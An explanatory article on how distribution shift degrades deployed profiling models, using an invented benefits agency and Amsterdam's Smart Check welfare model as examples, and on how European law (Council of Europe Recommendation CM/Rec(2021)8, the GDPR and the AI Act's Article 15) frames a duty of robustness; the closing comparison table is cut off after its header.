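# Robustness of deployed models to new input data

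## How new inputs make a trained model fail

A machine-learning model is a rule that software has fitted to past examples. Its robustness is how well it keeps performing when new cases differ from those examples. Some difference is almost unavoidable because developers fit a model to data from one period and place, and other people use it later and often elsewhere. The consequences are most serious when the cases are people, as when banks score loan applicants or welfare offices use models to select applications for checking. Data protection law calls this profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. European law requires many such systems to be robust.

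In an invented example, a benefits agency trains a model to predict whether an application contains a mistake that a caseworker should look into. The input, $x$, is everything the agency has on record about the applicant. The outcome, $y$, is whether a full check would find a mistake. In the agency's past cases, 90% of applicants were employees and 10% were self-employed. The model misjudges 5% of applications from employees and 20% of those from the self-employed, whose income varies from month to month and is harder to read off a form.

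### What a test set measures

The pattern of inputs and outcomes behind the agency's past cases is the training distribution, $P(x,y)$. The pattern that the model meets in use is the deployment distribution, $Q(x,y)$. A model $h$ has an expected error under each:

$$\varepsilon_P(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[h(x)\neq y],\qquad \varepsilon_Q(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}[h(x)\neq y].$$

The agency cares about $\varepsilon_Q$, but before release it can usually measure only $\varepsilon_P$. Developers split the past cases at random, train on one part and count the mistakes on the other. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, selects the rule with the lowest average error on the training data. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain that this works when $P$ and $Q$ are identical because, with enough examples, the average error on the sample converges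 to the expected error. Random splitting ensures that both the training and held-out cases come from $P$, but it does not make $Q$ resemble $P$.

For the invented agency, the held-out test gives 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. A larger held-out set would make that figure more precise but would still contain no information about next year's applicants. It is also hard to check that the two distributions match. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, point out that testing this statistically requires vast data sets when the inputs have many dimensions, so practitioners mostly rely on their knowledge of the field to justify the assumption.

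### Which part of the distribution changes

Distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y),$$

and the standard types of shift differ in which factor moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so that $P(x)\neq Q(x)$, while the relation between input and outcome, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Suppose layoffs push many people into freelance work, and the invented agency now receives 60% of its applications from employees and 40% from the self-employed. Applications within each group look the same as before, and the error rates remain 5% for employees and 20% for the self-employed. The overall error still rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%, because a larger share of applications comes from the group with the higher error rate.

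Concept shift, also called concept drift, is a change in $P(y\mid x)$. If the legislature changes which business expenses the self-employed may deduct, a form that used to be correct may now contain a mistake, even though its entries are the same. If this raises the model's error on the self-employed from 20% to 35%, the total error becomes 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 35% = 17%.

| Invented agency | Self-employed share | Error, employees | Error, self-employed | Overall error |
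|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 10% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| New mix of applicants | 40% | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| New mix and new rules | 40% | 5% | 35% | 17% |
| New rules with the old mix | 10% | 5% | 35% | 8% |

The last row is included because people often ask how much of a loss each type of shift caused, and the answer depends on the order in which the shifts are counted. If the mix changes first, the rule change accounts for 6 points of the 10.5-point increase from 6.5% to 17%. If the rules change first, they account for 1.5 points and the mix accounts for 9.

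In label shift, the outcomes change in frequency while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same: $P(y)\neq Q(y)$ but $P(x\mid y)=Q(x\mid y)$. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a system that comes close to this, Smart Check, which the city built to select welfare applications for investigation. The training data came from past investigations, and more than 50% of those cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applications in ordinary use. The model selected anyone with a risk score above 0.56.

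Label shift changes the probability of an outcome given the input by multiplying every applicant's odds by the same factor, which Bayes' rule determines exactly. Suppose for illustration that half of the applicants in the training data warranted investigation, that the true share in use was 7%, and that the scores matched observed frequencies in the training data. The factor is then (0.07/0.93)/(0.5/0.5), or about 0.075. An applicant with a score of 0.56 would have had about a 9% chance of warranting investigation, and the city would have needed a cut-off near 0.94 to select only people with at least a 56% chance.

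Before the pilot ended, the city had claimed in the Dutch government's algorithm register, overheid.nl, that the model could assess which applications merited investigation better than a staff member. In live use from June to August 2023, it mostly led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find something wrong than those under the old manual process. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off was probably too low and that raising it would have been easy. The original model had wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. The city reweighted it to remove this bias, but in the pilot the reweighted version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often. This reversal is harder to explain than the extra investigations, because a wrong base rate does not by itself produce it. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

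### How common concept shift is in records about people

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on United States census and traffic records from one place or time and tested them on another. By comparing the two populations on inputs common to both, they split each loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between input and outcome. A model trained in California to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars was 10.3 percentage points less accurate in Puerto Rico, and they attributed 89% of the loss to the changed relation. When they instead used only California data and artificially shifted the sample from younger to older people, accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and they attributed none of the loss to a change in the relation.

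Among 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed relation made up over half of the loss in 87.2% of cases (the paper's introduction gives 80%). This figure excludes pairs with smaller losses, and most of the pairs it covers compare places. The paper's main examples include only one comparison over time, on public insurance coverage in 2010 and 2017. In that case, accuracy fell by 6.4 points and the changed relation explained 13% of the loss. An agency that keeps a model in the same city for years is closer to this case than to the move to Puerto Rico, but one comparison is weak evidence of what the agency should expect. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later version of the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) that was revised in 2025, extends the work to eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds that changes in the relation are the most common.

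The likely reason is missing variables. Whether a person's income is high depends on things that no census form records, such as the local job market. Write $z$ for these. The relation that a model can fit is an average over them,

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x),$$

and if $z$ is distributed differently in Puerto Rico, the left side changes even though the way $x$ and $z$ together produce income does not. A photograph, by contrast, usually contains most of what a person needs to name the object in it. Much of the research on distribution shift has used images and text, and *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted how little of it concerned tables, the format in which banks and agencies keep their records. Findings from image research may therefore understate the trouble that a profiling system can run into.

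### Where the changes come from

New regions and populations are the most studied cause of failure. In a typical example, *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) reports that income models trained on a single state, even one as large as California or Texas, did not generalize well to the whole country. It is also hard to know in advance which type of shift a new region will bring, so *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) used state-to-state income data as a stress test. Its method improved on the alternatives, but its confidence intervals still missed the true value too often for several states, including California and New York.

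Inputs also change when an organisation records them differently. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that graded eye scans for diabetic damage as well as certified ophthalmologists did. In Thai clinics, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. A redesigned form can also make a profiling model fail. If the invented agency replaces one question about income with two, or makes a compulsory field optional, the model receives a different $x$ for the same person. Sometimes a new category appears that the form has no box for, such as income from delivery apps.

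Changes in law or policy affect the outcome, as in the invented expenses rule. The selection of cases has an earlier effect, on the training data. Amsterdam's 50% figure arose because the city trained its model on people whom caseworkers had already singled out. When outcomes are recorded only for such people, researchers call them selective labels. Nobody knows what checks would have found among everyone else, so the training data may misrepresent the whole population in more than its base rate. Finally, a model in use can change its own inputs, because people respond to its decisions.

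These causes do not correspond one-to-one with the types. A move to a new region can change both the mix of applicants and the relation between their records and the outcome. An agency that has identified the cause still has to find out which factor changed.

### Shortcut features

Some models fail on new inputs because they learned to rely on the wrong features. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut feature as one that helps a model perform well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from other distributions. Their best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so the classifier learned to use grass to predict "cow".

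A model trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Researchers found that it could identify the hospital with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, so the model could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital, using little information from the lungs.

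A random test set cannot expose this, as a small experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by position. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels all separated the two classes in the original data, so a network using any one of them would score equally well on a test set where all three still do. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain many such shortcuts.

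In the invented agency, suppose that one district office ran a campaign against errors and sent its worst files to be checked. The office code then predicts mistakes in the training data and in any random held-out part of it. When the agency merges its offices, the code loses its meaning and the model becomes less accurate. If the other fields are enough to judge an application, training missed a better rule that was available. But if the code stood in for something the agency never recorded, such as the quality of local advice to applicants, no rule based on the remaining fields can recover what is lost.

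### What a guarantee would have to assume

Learning theorists have worked out how far the error can rise. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for models that sort cases into two classes. Let $H$ be the set of rules from which the training procedure can choose. For every rule $h$ in $H$,

$$\varepsilon_Q(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P_x,Q_x)+\lambda .$$

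$\varepsilon_P(h)$ is the error under the training distribution, which the held-out test estimates. The divergence $d$ compares only the inputs, so it needs no outcomes. Any two rules in $H$ disagree on some share of cases under $P$ and some share under $Q$, and $d$ is twice the largest gap between those shares over all pairs of rules. Analysts can approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, since the more easily it separates them, the larger the divergence. With finite samples, the bound has an extra term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.

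The remaining term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum $\varepsilon_P(h')+\varepsilon_Q(h')$ that any single rule $h'$ in $H$ can achieve. It is small if one such rule works well on both distributions. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that $\lambda$ is zero if the true labelling rule is the same in both distributions and belongs to $H$.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint rule, $h^*$. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a deployment case, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so $\varepsilon_Q(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_Q(h^*)$ plus their disagreement rate under $Q$. By the definition of $d$, this disagreement rate exceeds the one under $P$ by at most $\frac12 d$. Under $P$, the rules can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most $\varepsilon_P(h)+\varepsilon_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities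 gives the bound.

The bound can be very loose. In the invented agency, the self-employed share rises from 10% to 40%. If $H$ contains two rules that disagree on exactly the self-employed, then $\frac12 d$ is 0.30, and the bound caps the error at 36.5% plus $\lambda$. The actual error was 11%. The bound is more useful for showing which of its terms can reveal a rise in error. When the expenses rule changes, the inputs do not, so the first two terms stay the same while the true error climbs to 17%. Only $\lambda$ can reflect the change, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating it usually requires some labelled cases from deployment. To get these, the agency would have to carry out full checks on some new applications.

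Without an assumption linking $P$ and $Q$, there is no guarantee that a model will work on new data. However accurate the model was on past data, the true outcome in deployment could always be the opposite of its prediction. Its error would then be 100%, and neither the training data nor any number of unlabelled new inputs could rule this out. This case is extreme, but error can also be very high under assumptions that do link $P$ and $Q$. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that assuming covariate shift alone is not enough. The inputs must also be similar, and some available rule must do well on both distributions. If the agency had no self-employed applicants in its training data, knowing that the relation between their records and the outcome had stayed constant would not help, because the agency never saw that relation.

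The missing assumption has to come from knowledge of the forms, the rules and the people, or else from labelled cases collected in deployment.

### Robust in what respect, and to what

It follows that "this model is robust" is an unfinished statement. Freiesleben and Grote complete it with four specifications: what must stay stable, what may vary, over what range, and how large a deviation is acceptable. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, put the core of this as "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For a deployed model the definition can take the form

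$$|m_Q(h)-m_P(h)|\le\tau\quad\text{for every } Q \text{ in a stated set},$$

where $m$ is the chosen measure of performance and $\tau$ the tolerance.

Whether a model counts as robust can depend on the measure. Suppose the invented agency requires its overall error to stay within 5 percentage points of 6.5% while the self-employed share of applicants varies between 10% and 40%. The model passes, because its error is 11% at a 40% share, and it would still pass up to a share of about 43%. It fails if the requirement also covers the new expenses rule. If the agency instead measures error within each group, the change of mix has no effect, because the error stays at 20% for self-employed applicants and 5% for the rest. By that measure the model is perfectly robust to the mix, even though it misjudges one in five self-employed applicants. A robustness requirement therefore also needs a minimum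 level of performance, since a model's error can be stable but high.

The kind of error also matters. An agency that fears wrongful investigations will want the rate of false flags to hold steady, while one that fears overpayment will watch the overpayments the model misses. Some official definitions leave no room for this choice. Tamponi and colleagues report that a technical document on neural networks, adopted as a European standard, describes robustness as keeping the level of performance under any circumstances. No model meets that definition if it is read literally, because every fixed rule is always wrong on some $Q$.

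The changes described so far happen without anyone trying to defeat the model. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for inputs that produce a wrong prediction. For example, adding noise too faint to see to an image of a harmless mole can make a classifier label it malignant. Average error on naturally occurring cases is a poor guide to this danger, because an attacker can find an input that would almost never arise by chance and submit it repeatedly. Tests for attacks therefore have to search for the worst input an opponent could construct, rather than sample from plausible new populations as tests for ordinary change do.

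Profiling people also produces cases between deliberate attacks and natural distribution shift. Freiesleben and Grote mention people who make small financial transactions to raise their credit score. These people want a better result for themselves and have no interest in breaking the system, but if enough of them do this, the transactions stop predicting who repays. To the lender this looks like concept shift, but it happens because people have learned how the score works.

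## Why the law asks profiling systems to be robust

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)8* (2021), on profiling, contains the most direct European statement about robustness to new data: "Controllers ensure the robustness of the model in case of new data input." The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. A controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data, such as the benefits agency in the invented example.

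The principle in this sentence binds the agency only if the agency's own country has written it into law. In the text, adopted on 3 November 2021, the Committee of Ministers recommended that governments take the principles into account in their law and practice and promote them among companies and other bodies.

The recommendation builds on Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. Convention 108+ needs 38 ratifications to enter into force, and Moldova's, on 15 May 2026, was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The 1981 version continues to bind the states that joined it. Four more ratifications would make Convention 108+ binding on the states that have ratified it, but the recommendation would still not be legally binding.

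### What the recommendation expects of controllers

Under paragraph 3.10, controllers should correct whatever makes their data inaccurate and limit the risks of error and bias inherent in profiling. Under paragraph 3.11, they should also re-evaluate, "periodically and within a reasonable time", the quality of the data and of the statistical inferences they use. The inclusion of inferences is important because an inference can go out of date while every record stays correct. In the invented agency, the new rule on business expenses made the model less accurate without changing any entry on a form. A review of data quality would miss the problem, and the agency would notice it only by comparing recent predictions with the results of recent full checks.

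Under paragraph 7.7, controllers should have procedures for breakdowns, errors and inconsistencies throughout the system's life cycle. They should also check regularly that the system is reliable and that its results are "consistent with the model and reproducible". Reproducible results can still be wrong. After the expenses rule changes, the invented agency's model still gives the same form the same score every time, as its developers intended, but it misjudges more than a third of self-employed applicants. Paragraph 7.7 also covers attacks and other manipulation, so the drafters treated these separately from new data.

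Under paragraph 7.8, which contains the sentence on new data, controllers should also critically assess whether their data are representative, meet "specific thresholds of accuracy" and examine how the results affect people, including any discrimination. The paragraph gives no figures for these thresholds and names no measure of accuracy. Freiesleben and Grote require four specifications for a robustness claim. The sentence on new data gives only one of them, what may vary, and is vague about it. "New data input" could mean new people for the model to score, new data for retraining it, or fields that the old form did not have.

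The drafting history gives some help. Before the recommendation, the treaty's consultative committee published the Council of Europe's *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2020), a report by a computer scientist and a lawyer whose views do not necessarily reflect official policy. Its section 3.3, on data security, describes the removal of bias as an "obligation of means", a civil-law term for a duty to make proper efforts rather than to achieve a result. It also holds that assessment should begin at the design stage and continue afterwards, and that a controller who uses someone else's algorithm should insist on seeing the test results. A footnote quotes an EU expert group on reliability, inconsistencies, attacks and reproducible outcomes in wording very close to paragraph 7.7. The section does not discuss new data input.

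The report's technical part contains a better clue to paragraph 7.8. It divides machine learning into a training phase and a prediction phase. For example, an estate agency fits a formula to past sales, then applies it to properties coming onto the market. The report calls the formula's accuracy in estimating the new prices a hypothesis. The recommendation defines a model in almost the same words as this passage, so "new data input" most naturally means the cases a model is applied to in the prediction phase.

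If the obligation of means extends to those cases, a controller must test for changes and respond to them but need not guarantee the outcome. This limit would be sensible, because no one can guarantee a model's performance on new data without assuming something about how the data may change. However, the verb "ensure" in paragraph 7.8 suggests a stricter duty, and the preparatory report does not resolve the question.

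### Why people cannot correct these errors themselves

The preamble to the recommendation contains the main reasons for regulating profiling. Profiling places people in predetermined categories, "very often without their knowledge", and automatically applying pre-established rules of inference can make the results inaccurate. The Committee of Ministers also pointed out that profiling can affect children and other vulnerable people for the rest of their lives.

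These reasons support a duty of robustness in particular because a profile is based partly on other people's data. Even if every entry on an applicant's form to the invented agency is correct, the score depends on what caseworkers found when they checked people with similar forms. The applicant can correct a wrong entry but cannot correct a pattern that no longer holds. In a comparable example from the preparatory report, a bank refuses someone credit because of an average wage and an address in a particular district, while a person with the same wage in another district gets the loan.

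Individual complaints are also a poor way to discover that a model has become less accurate. Suppose the invented agency receives 4,000 applications a year from self-employed people. When the expenses rule changes, the number of these applicants the model misjudges rises from 800 to 1,400. Each of them sees only one decision, and the model might have made the same mistake under the old rules. Only the agency has the records needed to detect the increase, so it makes sense to give the agency the duty to look for it.

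*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) reports that the European Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, accepted that businesses would have to make sure their products work anyway, but wanted legal requirements so that substandard operators would improve. In profiling, even competent operators have a weaker incentive than this suggests, because the people who suffer from the errors are usually not the ones who buy the system. A lender that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower loses some interest income but never finds out, because nobody observes whether a person repays a loan they did not get. A benefits agency has even less incentive, because a wronged applicant cannot turn to a competitor.

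### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has bound controllers since 25 May 2018. Article 4(4) defines profiling in nearly the same words as the recommendation. The regulation does not expressly require a model to be robust to new inputs, so any such duty has to come from more general provisions.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing, including profiling, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Recital 71 states that controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the factors that lead to inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.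 A recital explains the purpose of the articles but does not create obligations by itself.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had produced a score for a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, since the bank could not explain a score whose workings only SCHUFA knew.

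The judgment also gave Recital 71 more weight. The Court said that national law authorising automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, including an obligation on the controller to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise errors. Many public authorities rely on this exception for decisions authorised by law, because their powers come from legislation. It is hard to see how a statistical procedure could remain appropriate if the controller never checked whether it still worked on current applicants. However, the Court did not say this, and the case did not concern a model whose inputs had changed.

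Whether Article 22 applies to the invented agency depends largely on what caseworkers do with a flag. If they routinely suspend or refuse benefits because of it, the agency would have trouble arguing that the article does not apply. If a flag leads to a full and open-minded check, it may be only a step before the decision. Article 22 is therefore an uncertain basis for a general duty of robustness, because many profiling systems only advise people, and offices differ in how far they follow the advice.

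### Whether a prediction can be inaccurate

A broader duty might follow from the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), which covers all processing of personal data. It requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". The argument is that a score attached to a named person is also personal data, so a controller that stores and uses wrong scores violates the principle just as it would by storing a wrong birth date.

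The data protection authorities of the EU states largely supported this reading in WP251, their guidelines on profiling and automated decisions, last revised on 6 February 2018. Under the guidelines, controllers should consider accuracy when they collect and analyse data and when they build and apply a profile. The right to rectification covers the score as well as the data used to produce it. The guidelines are not binding, although the European Data Protection Board, the authorities' joint body, later endorsed them.

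The case law is less clear. In *YS and Others* (2014), the Court of Justice ruled that the legal analysis in a file on a residence permit was not itself personal data, partly because the applicant could not check it for accuracy as one checks a fact. An organisation could argue by analogy that its score is an analysis of facts about a person and that only the facts need to be accurate. But in *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, and it treated an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers as the candidate's data. It added that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a wrong exam answer is an accurate record of what the candidate knew. A risk score resembles an examiner's comments more than a legal analysis, since it evaluates the person. Both judgments applied the directive that preceded the GDPR, and neither involved a statistical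 model.

Even if the score is personal data, showing that it is wrong may be impossible. The guidelines give the example of a surgery whose computer places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. Even if the patient never becomes ill, the profile is not necessarily inaccurate, because it meant only that the risk was higher. By the same logic, an applicant who was flagged as likely to have made a mistake, but had made none, could not call the score false.

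This objection holds for one person at a time. A probability is also a claim about how often something happens among people with the same score, and a controller can test that claim. If $s(x)$ is the score of an applicant with record $x$, and $Q$ is the deployment distribution, the scores are accurate in this sense when

$$\Pr_Q\big(y=1\mid s(x)=s\big)=s$$

for every value of $s$ that the model assigns. This agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. The guidelines defend the heart disease profile because it may be correct as a matter of statistics, and a change in the population can make that defence fail. In the illustration based on Amsterdam's Smart Check, a score of 0.56 corresponded to only about a 9% chance that an application warranted investigation. A city that kept such a score on file would be recording something false about that whole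 group of applicants, even though no single applicant could prove it.

The reply establishes a fairly limited duty. If 7% of applications contain mistakes, a model that gives everyone a score of 7% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to check. An applicant's probability also depends on which facts the model uses. It may be 9% among people of the same age and income and 30% among people in the same occupation, and both figures can be correct. Article 5(1)(d) was also written with erasing and rectifying data in mind, and retraining a model goes further. The accuracy principle is therefore most persuasive where the controller knows that a base rate has changed and could easily rescale the scores. It gives much weaker support to a general requirement that models continue to perform well.

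### Which profiling systems fall under Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, dated 13 June 2024, explicitly requires high-risk systems to be robust. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education, employment, credit and public benefits. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or merely prepares an assessment. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so an Annex III system that does so is always high-risk and must meet Article 15.

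Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. A music service that predicts what its users will like is profiling them, but recommending songs is not one of the uses in Annex III. The list does include systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. It would not help the invented agency to argue that its model only does preparatory work for the caseworkers who make the decisions, since the model evaluates applicants on the basis of their personal data. The agency would have a better chance arguing that predicting a mistake differs from evaluating eligibility. But the mistakes that caseworkers look for usually affect whether someone should be paid, and how much, so it is safer to assume that the system belongs on the list.

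The requirements apply to the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market or puts it into service. The deployer, which uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. An agency that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(4) requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup plans.

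Read literally, this wording does not fit distribution shift very well, because a higher share of self-employed applicants is not an error, a fault or an inconsistency. But Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act's term "robustness" corresponds to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, which means maintaining performance when the data shift or contain noise. *Recital 75*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this reading. It lists limitations of the system and "unexpected situations" among the problems that systems should withstand. It also suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt operation outside predetermined boundaries, and states that wrong or biased outputs can harm fundamental rights. Article 15(1) supports it too, because a model whose error rises from 6.5% to 17% hardly performs consistently.

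Article 15(5) treats deliberate interference as a cybersecurity issue and covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. People who rearrange their finances to get a better credit score don't fit this description well, because they submit true information through the normal channel. Article 15(4), which refers to interaction with people, fits them better, so a provider should probably treat their behaviour as a robustness issue.

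The recommendation refers to the robustness of the model, while the AI Act regulates the whole system, including its databases, interfaces and processing steps. Nolte and colleagues infer that providers should assess each component before judging overall performance. Looking at the whole system can help a provider. If the invented agency's model fails on freelancers but the software reliably passes their applications to caseworkers, the system may still be robust.

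### Disputes over "appropriate", "consistently" and "lifecycle"

The AI Act does not specify how robust a system must be. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which sounds more lenient than "as resilient as possible" in Article 15(4). Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating the first as a general principle and the second as its specific meaning for robustness. They qualify this strict reading by noting that, under Articles 8 and 9, providers take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the requirements against each other, and may leave an acceptable residual risk.

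The qualification is necessary because maximum robustness would sometimes make a system worse. The invented agency's overall error depends on the mix of applicants only because its model does worse on the self-employed. If the model misjudged employees just as often, its overall error would stay at 20% whatever the mix. The model would then be perfectly robust to a change in the mix, but no applicant would benefit. "As resilient as possible" can only reasonably mean as resilient as possible without giving up more accuracy than the added stability is worth.

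Nolte and colleagues also observe that the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against unintended problems but only "resilient" against attacks. They suggest that this is because unintended problems are mostly within the provider's control. That explanation works less well for distribution shift than for software faults, because no provider controls a recession or a new tax rule. But providers can control whether anyone checks for the effects of such changes, and a high standard of care is easier to defend if it applies to those checks.

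Developers usually measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on the original data with its accuracy on changed data, so the meaning of accuracy affects robustness too. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, explain that the Act uses "accuracy" broadly for how well a system does its intended task. The provider has to choose and justify the measures. The proportion of correct predictions can be misleading when one outcome is rare. In Amsterdam, where caseworkers flagged about 7% of applications, a model that never flagged anyone would have agreed with them 93% of the time. If that share then rose to 10%, the model's accuracy would fall by only 3 percentage points, and it would look robust even though it flagged no applications in either period.

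Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that such choices involve value judgments, because each measure gives some errors more weight than others. They found no adopted standards, guidelines or case law that clarified the appropriate level of accuracy, and they expect the planned technical standard on accuracy and robustness to deal mostly with procedure. Nolte and colleagues warn of a related problem that resembles "fairness hacking", where developers pick whichever measure makes their model look fair. A provider could likewise pick whichever measure makes its model look robust, which is a good reason to fix the measure and the tolerance before seeing the results.

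The Act does not define "consistently" either. Nolte and colleagues take one option from the research literature, which is to measure the variance of a performance metric over time and count low variance as consistent performance. But variance ignores the order of the measurements. Suppose the invented agency finds error rates of 6.5%, 8%, 9.5% and 11% in four successive quarters. The variance is about 2.8 squared percentage points. It would be the same if the order were 8%, 11%, 6.5% and 9.5%, although the first sequence shows a model in steady decline and the second may show only fluctuation. A provider needs a limit on how far performance may move from the level measured at release, and preferably also a test for a trend.

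"Lifecycle" could mean the period in which a system is in use, or everything from design to decommissioning. Article 12 of the Act uses "lifetime", and it is unclear whether the drafters meant something different by it. Nolte and colleagues point out that the requirements generally do not apply during research and development, unless developers test the system in real-world conditions. But they add that "lifecycle" may still oblige providers to consider robustness at the design stage. The ambiguity matters little for a deployed model, since both readings include the whole time it is in use.

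Finally, it is unclear how the law treats some systems that influence their own future inputs. Article 15(4) requires providers to address such feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. A fixed model can also change the population it scores, for instance when a lender's decisions affect who applies next. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider of a fixed model may still have to address this effect under Article 15(1), because it can reduce accuracy. An agency that retrains its model once a year on the cases the model selected falls between these situations and should not assume it is exempt.

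### When the AI Act's duties begin

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as noted in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). According to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

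The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave providers and deployers of some high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. This applied to systems that were already in use before the high-risk duties began and whose design did not change significantly.

The Omnibus left the wording of Article 15 and the rule on profiling in Article 6(3) unchanged. It added a rule that systems meeting certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. There is no equivalent rule for robustness. The Commission can also limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where product safety law offers at least equal protection, but this applies to AI in regulated products, not to the uses in Annex III.

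Another change should make robustness easier to measure for particular groups. A new Article 4a allows deployers, as well as providers, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They must first establish that other data would not suffice, then restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Without this data, an agency may be unable to tell whether a new mix of applicants has raised the error for an ethnic minority.

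During the delay, the GDPR continues to apply to personal data under Article 2(7) of the amended Act, with two stated qualifications, one of which is the new permission for bias detection. Until December 2027, the invented agency has no duty under Article 15 of the Act, but it must still comply with the GDPR's accuracy principle and, where its decisions are automated, with Article 22 of the GDPR.

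### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 55, as adopted in 2024, providers of models with systemic risk must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues found no corresponding robustness requirement for general-purpose models of any kind, and the Act does not explain its absence. They suggest political negotiations may be the reason, since the Commission's first draft did not cover general-purpose models.

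A profiling system built on such a model must still comply with Article 15. If the invented agency replaced its model with a language model that reads applications, the system's provider would be responsible for making the complete system robust. The provider may know little about how the language model was trained or when its supplier will change it. Article 25(4), in the version of the European Union's Omnibus, partly addresses this problem by requiring the supplier and the provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the models under an open-source licence.

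### The legal sources compared

| Source | Requirement | Addressee | Binding force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
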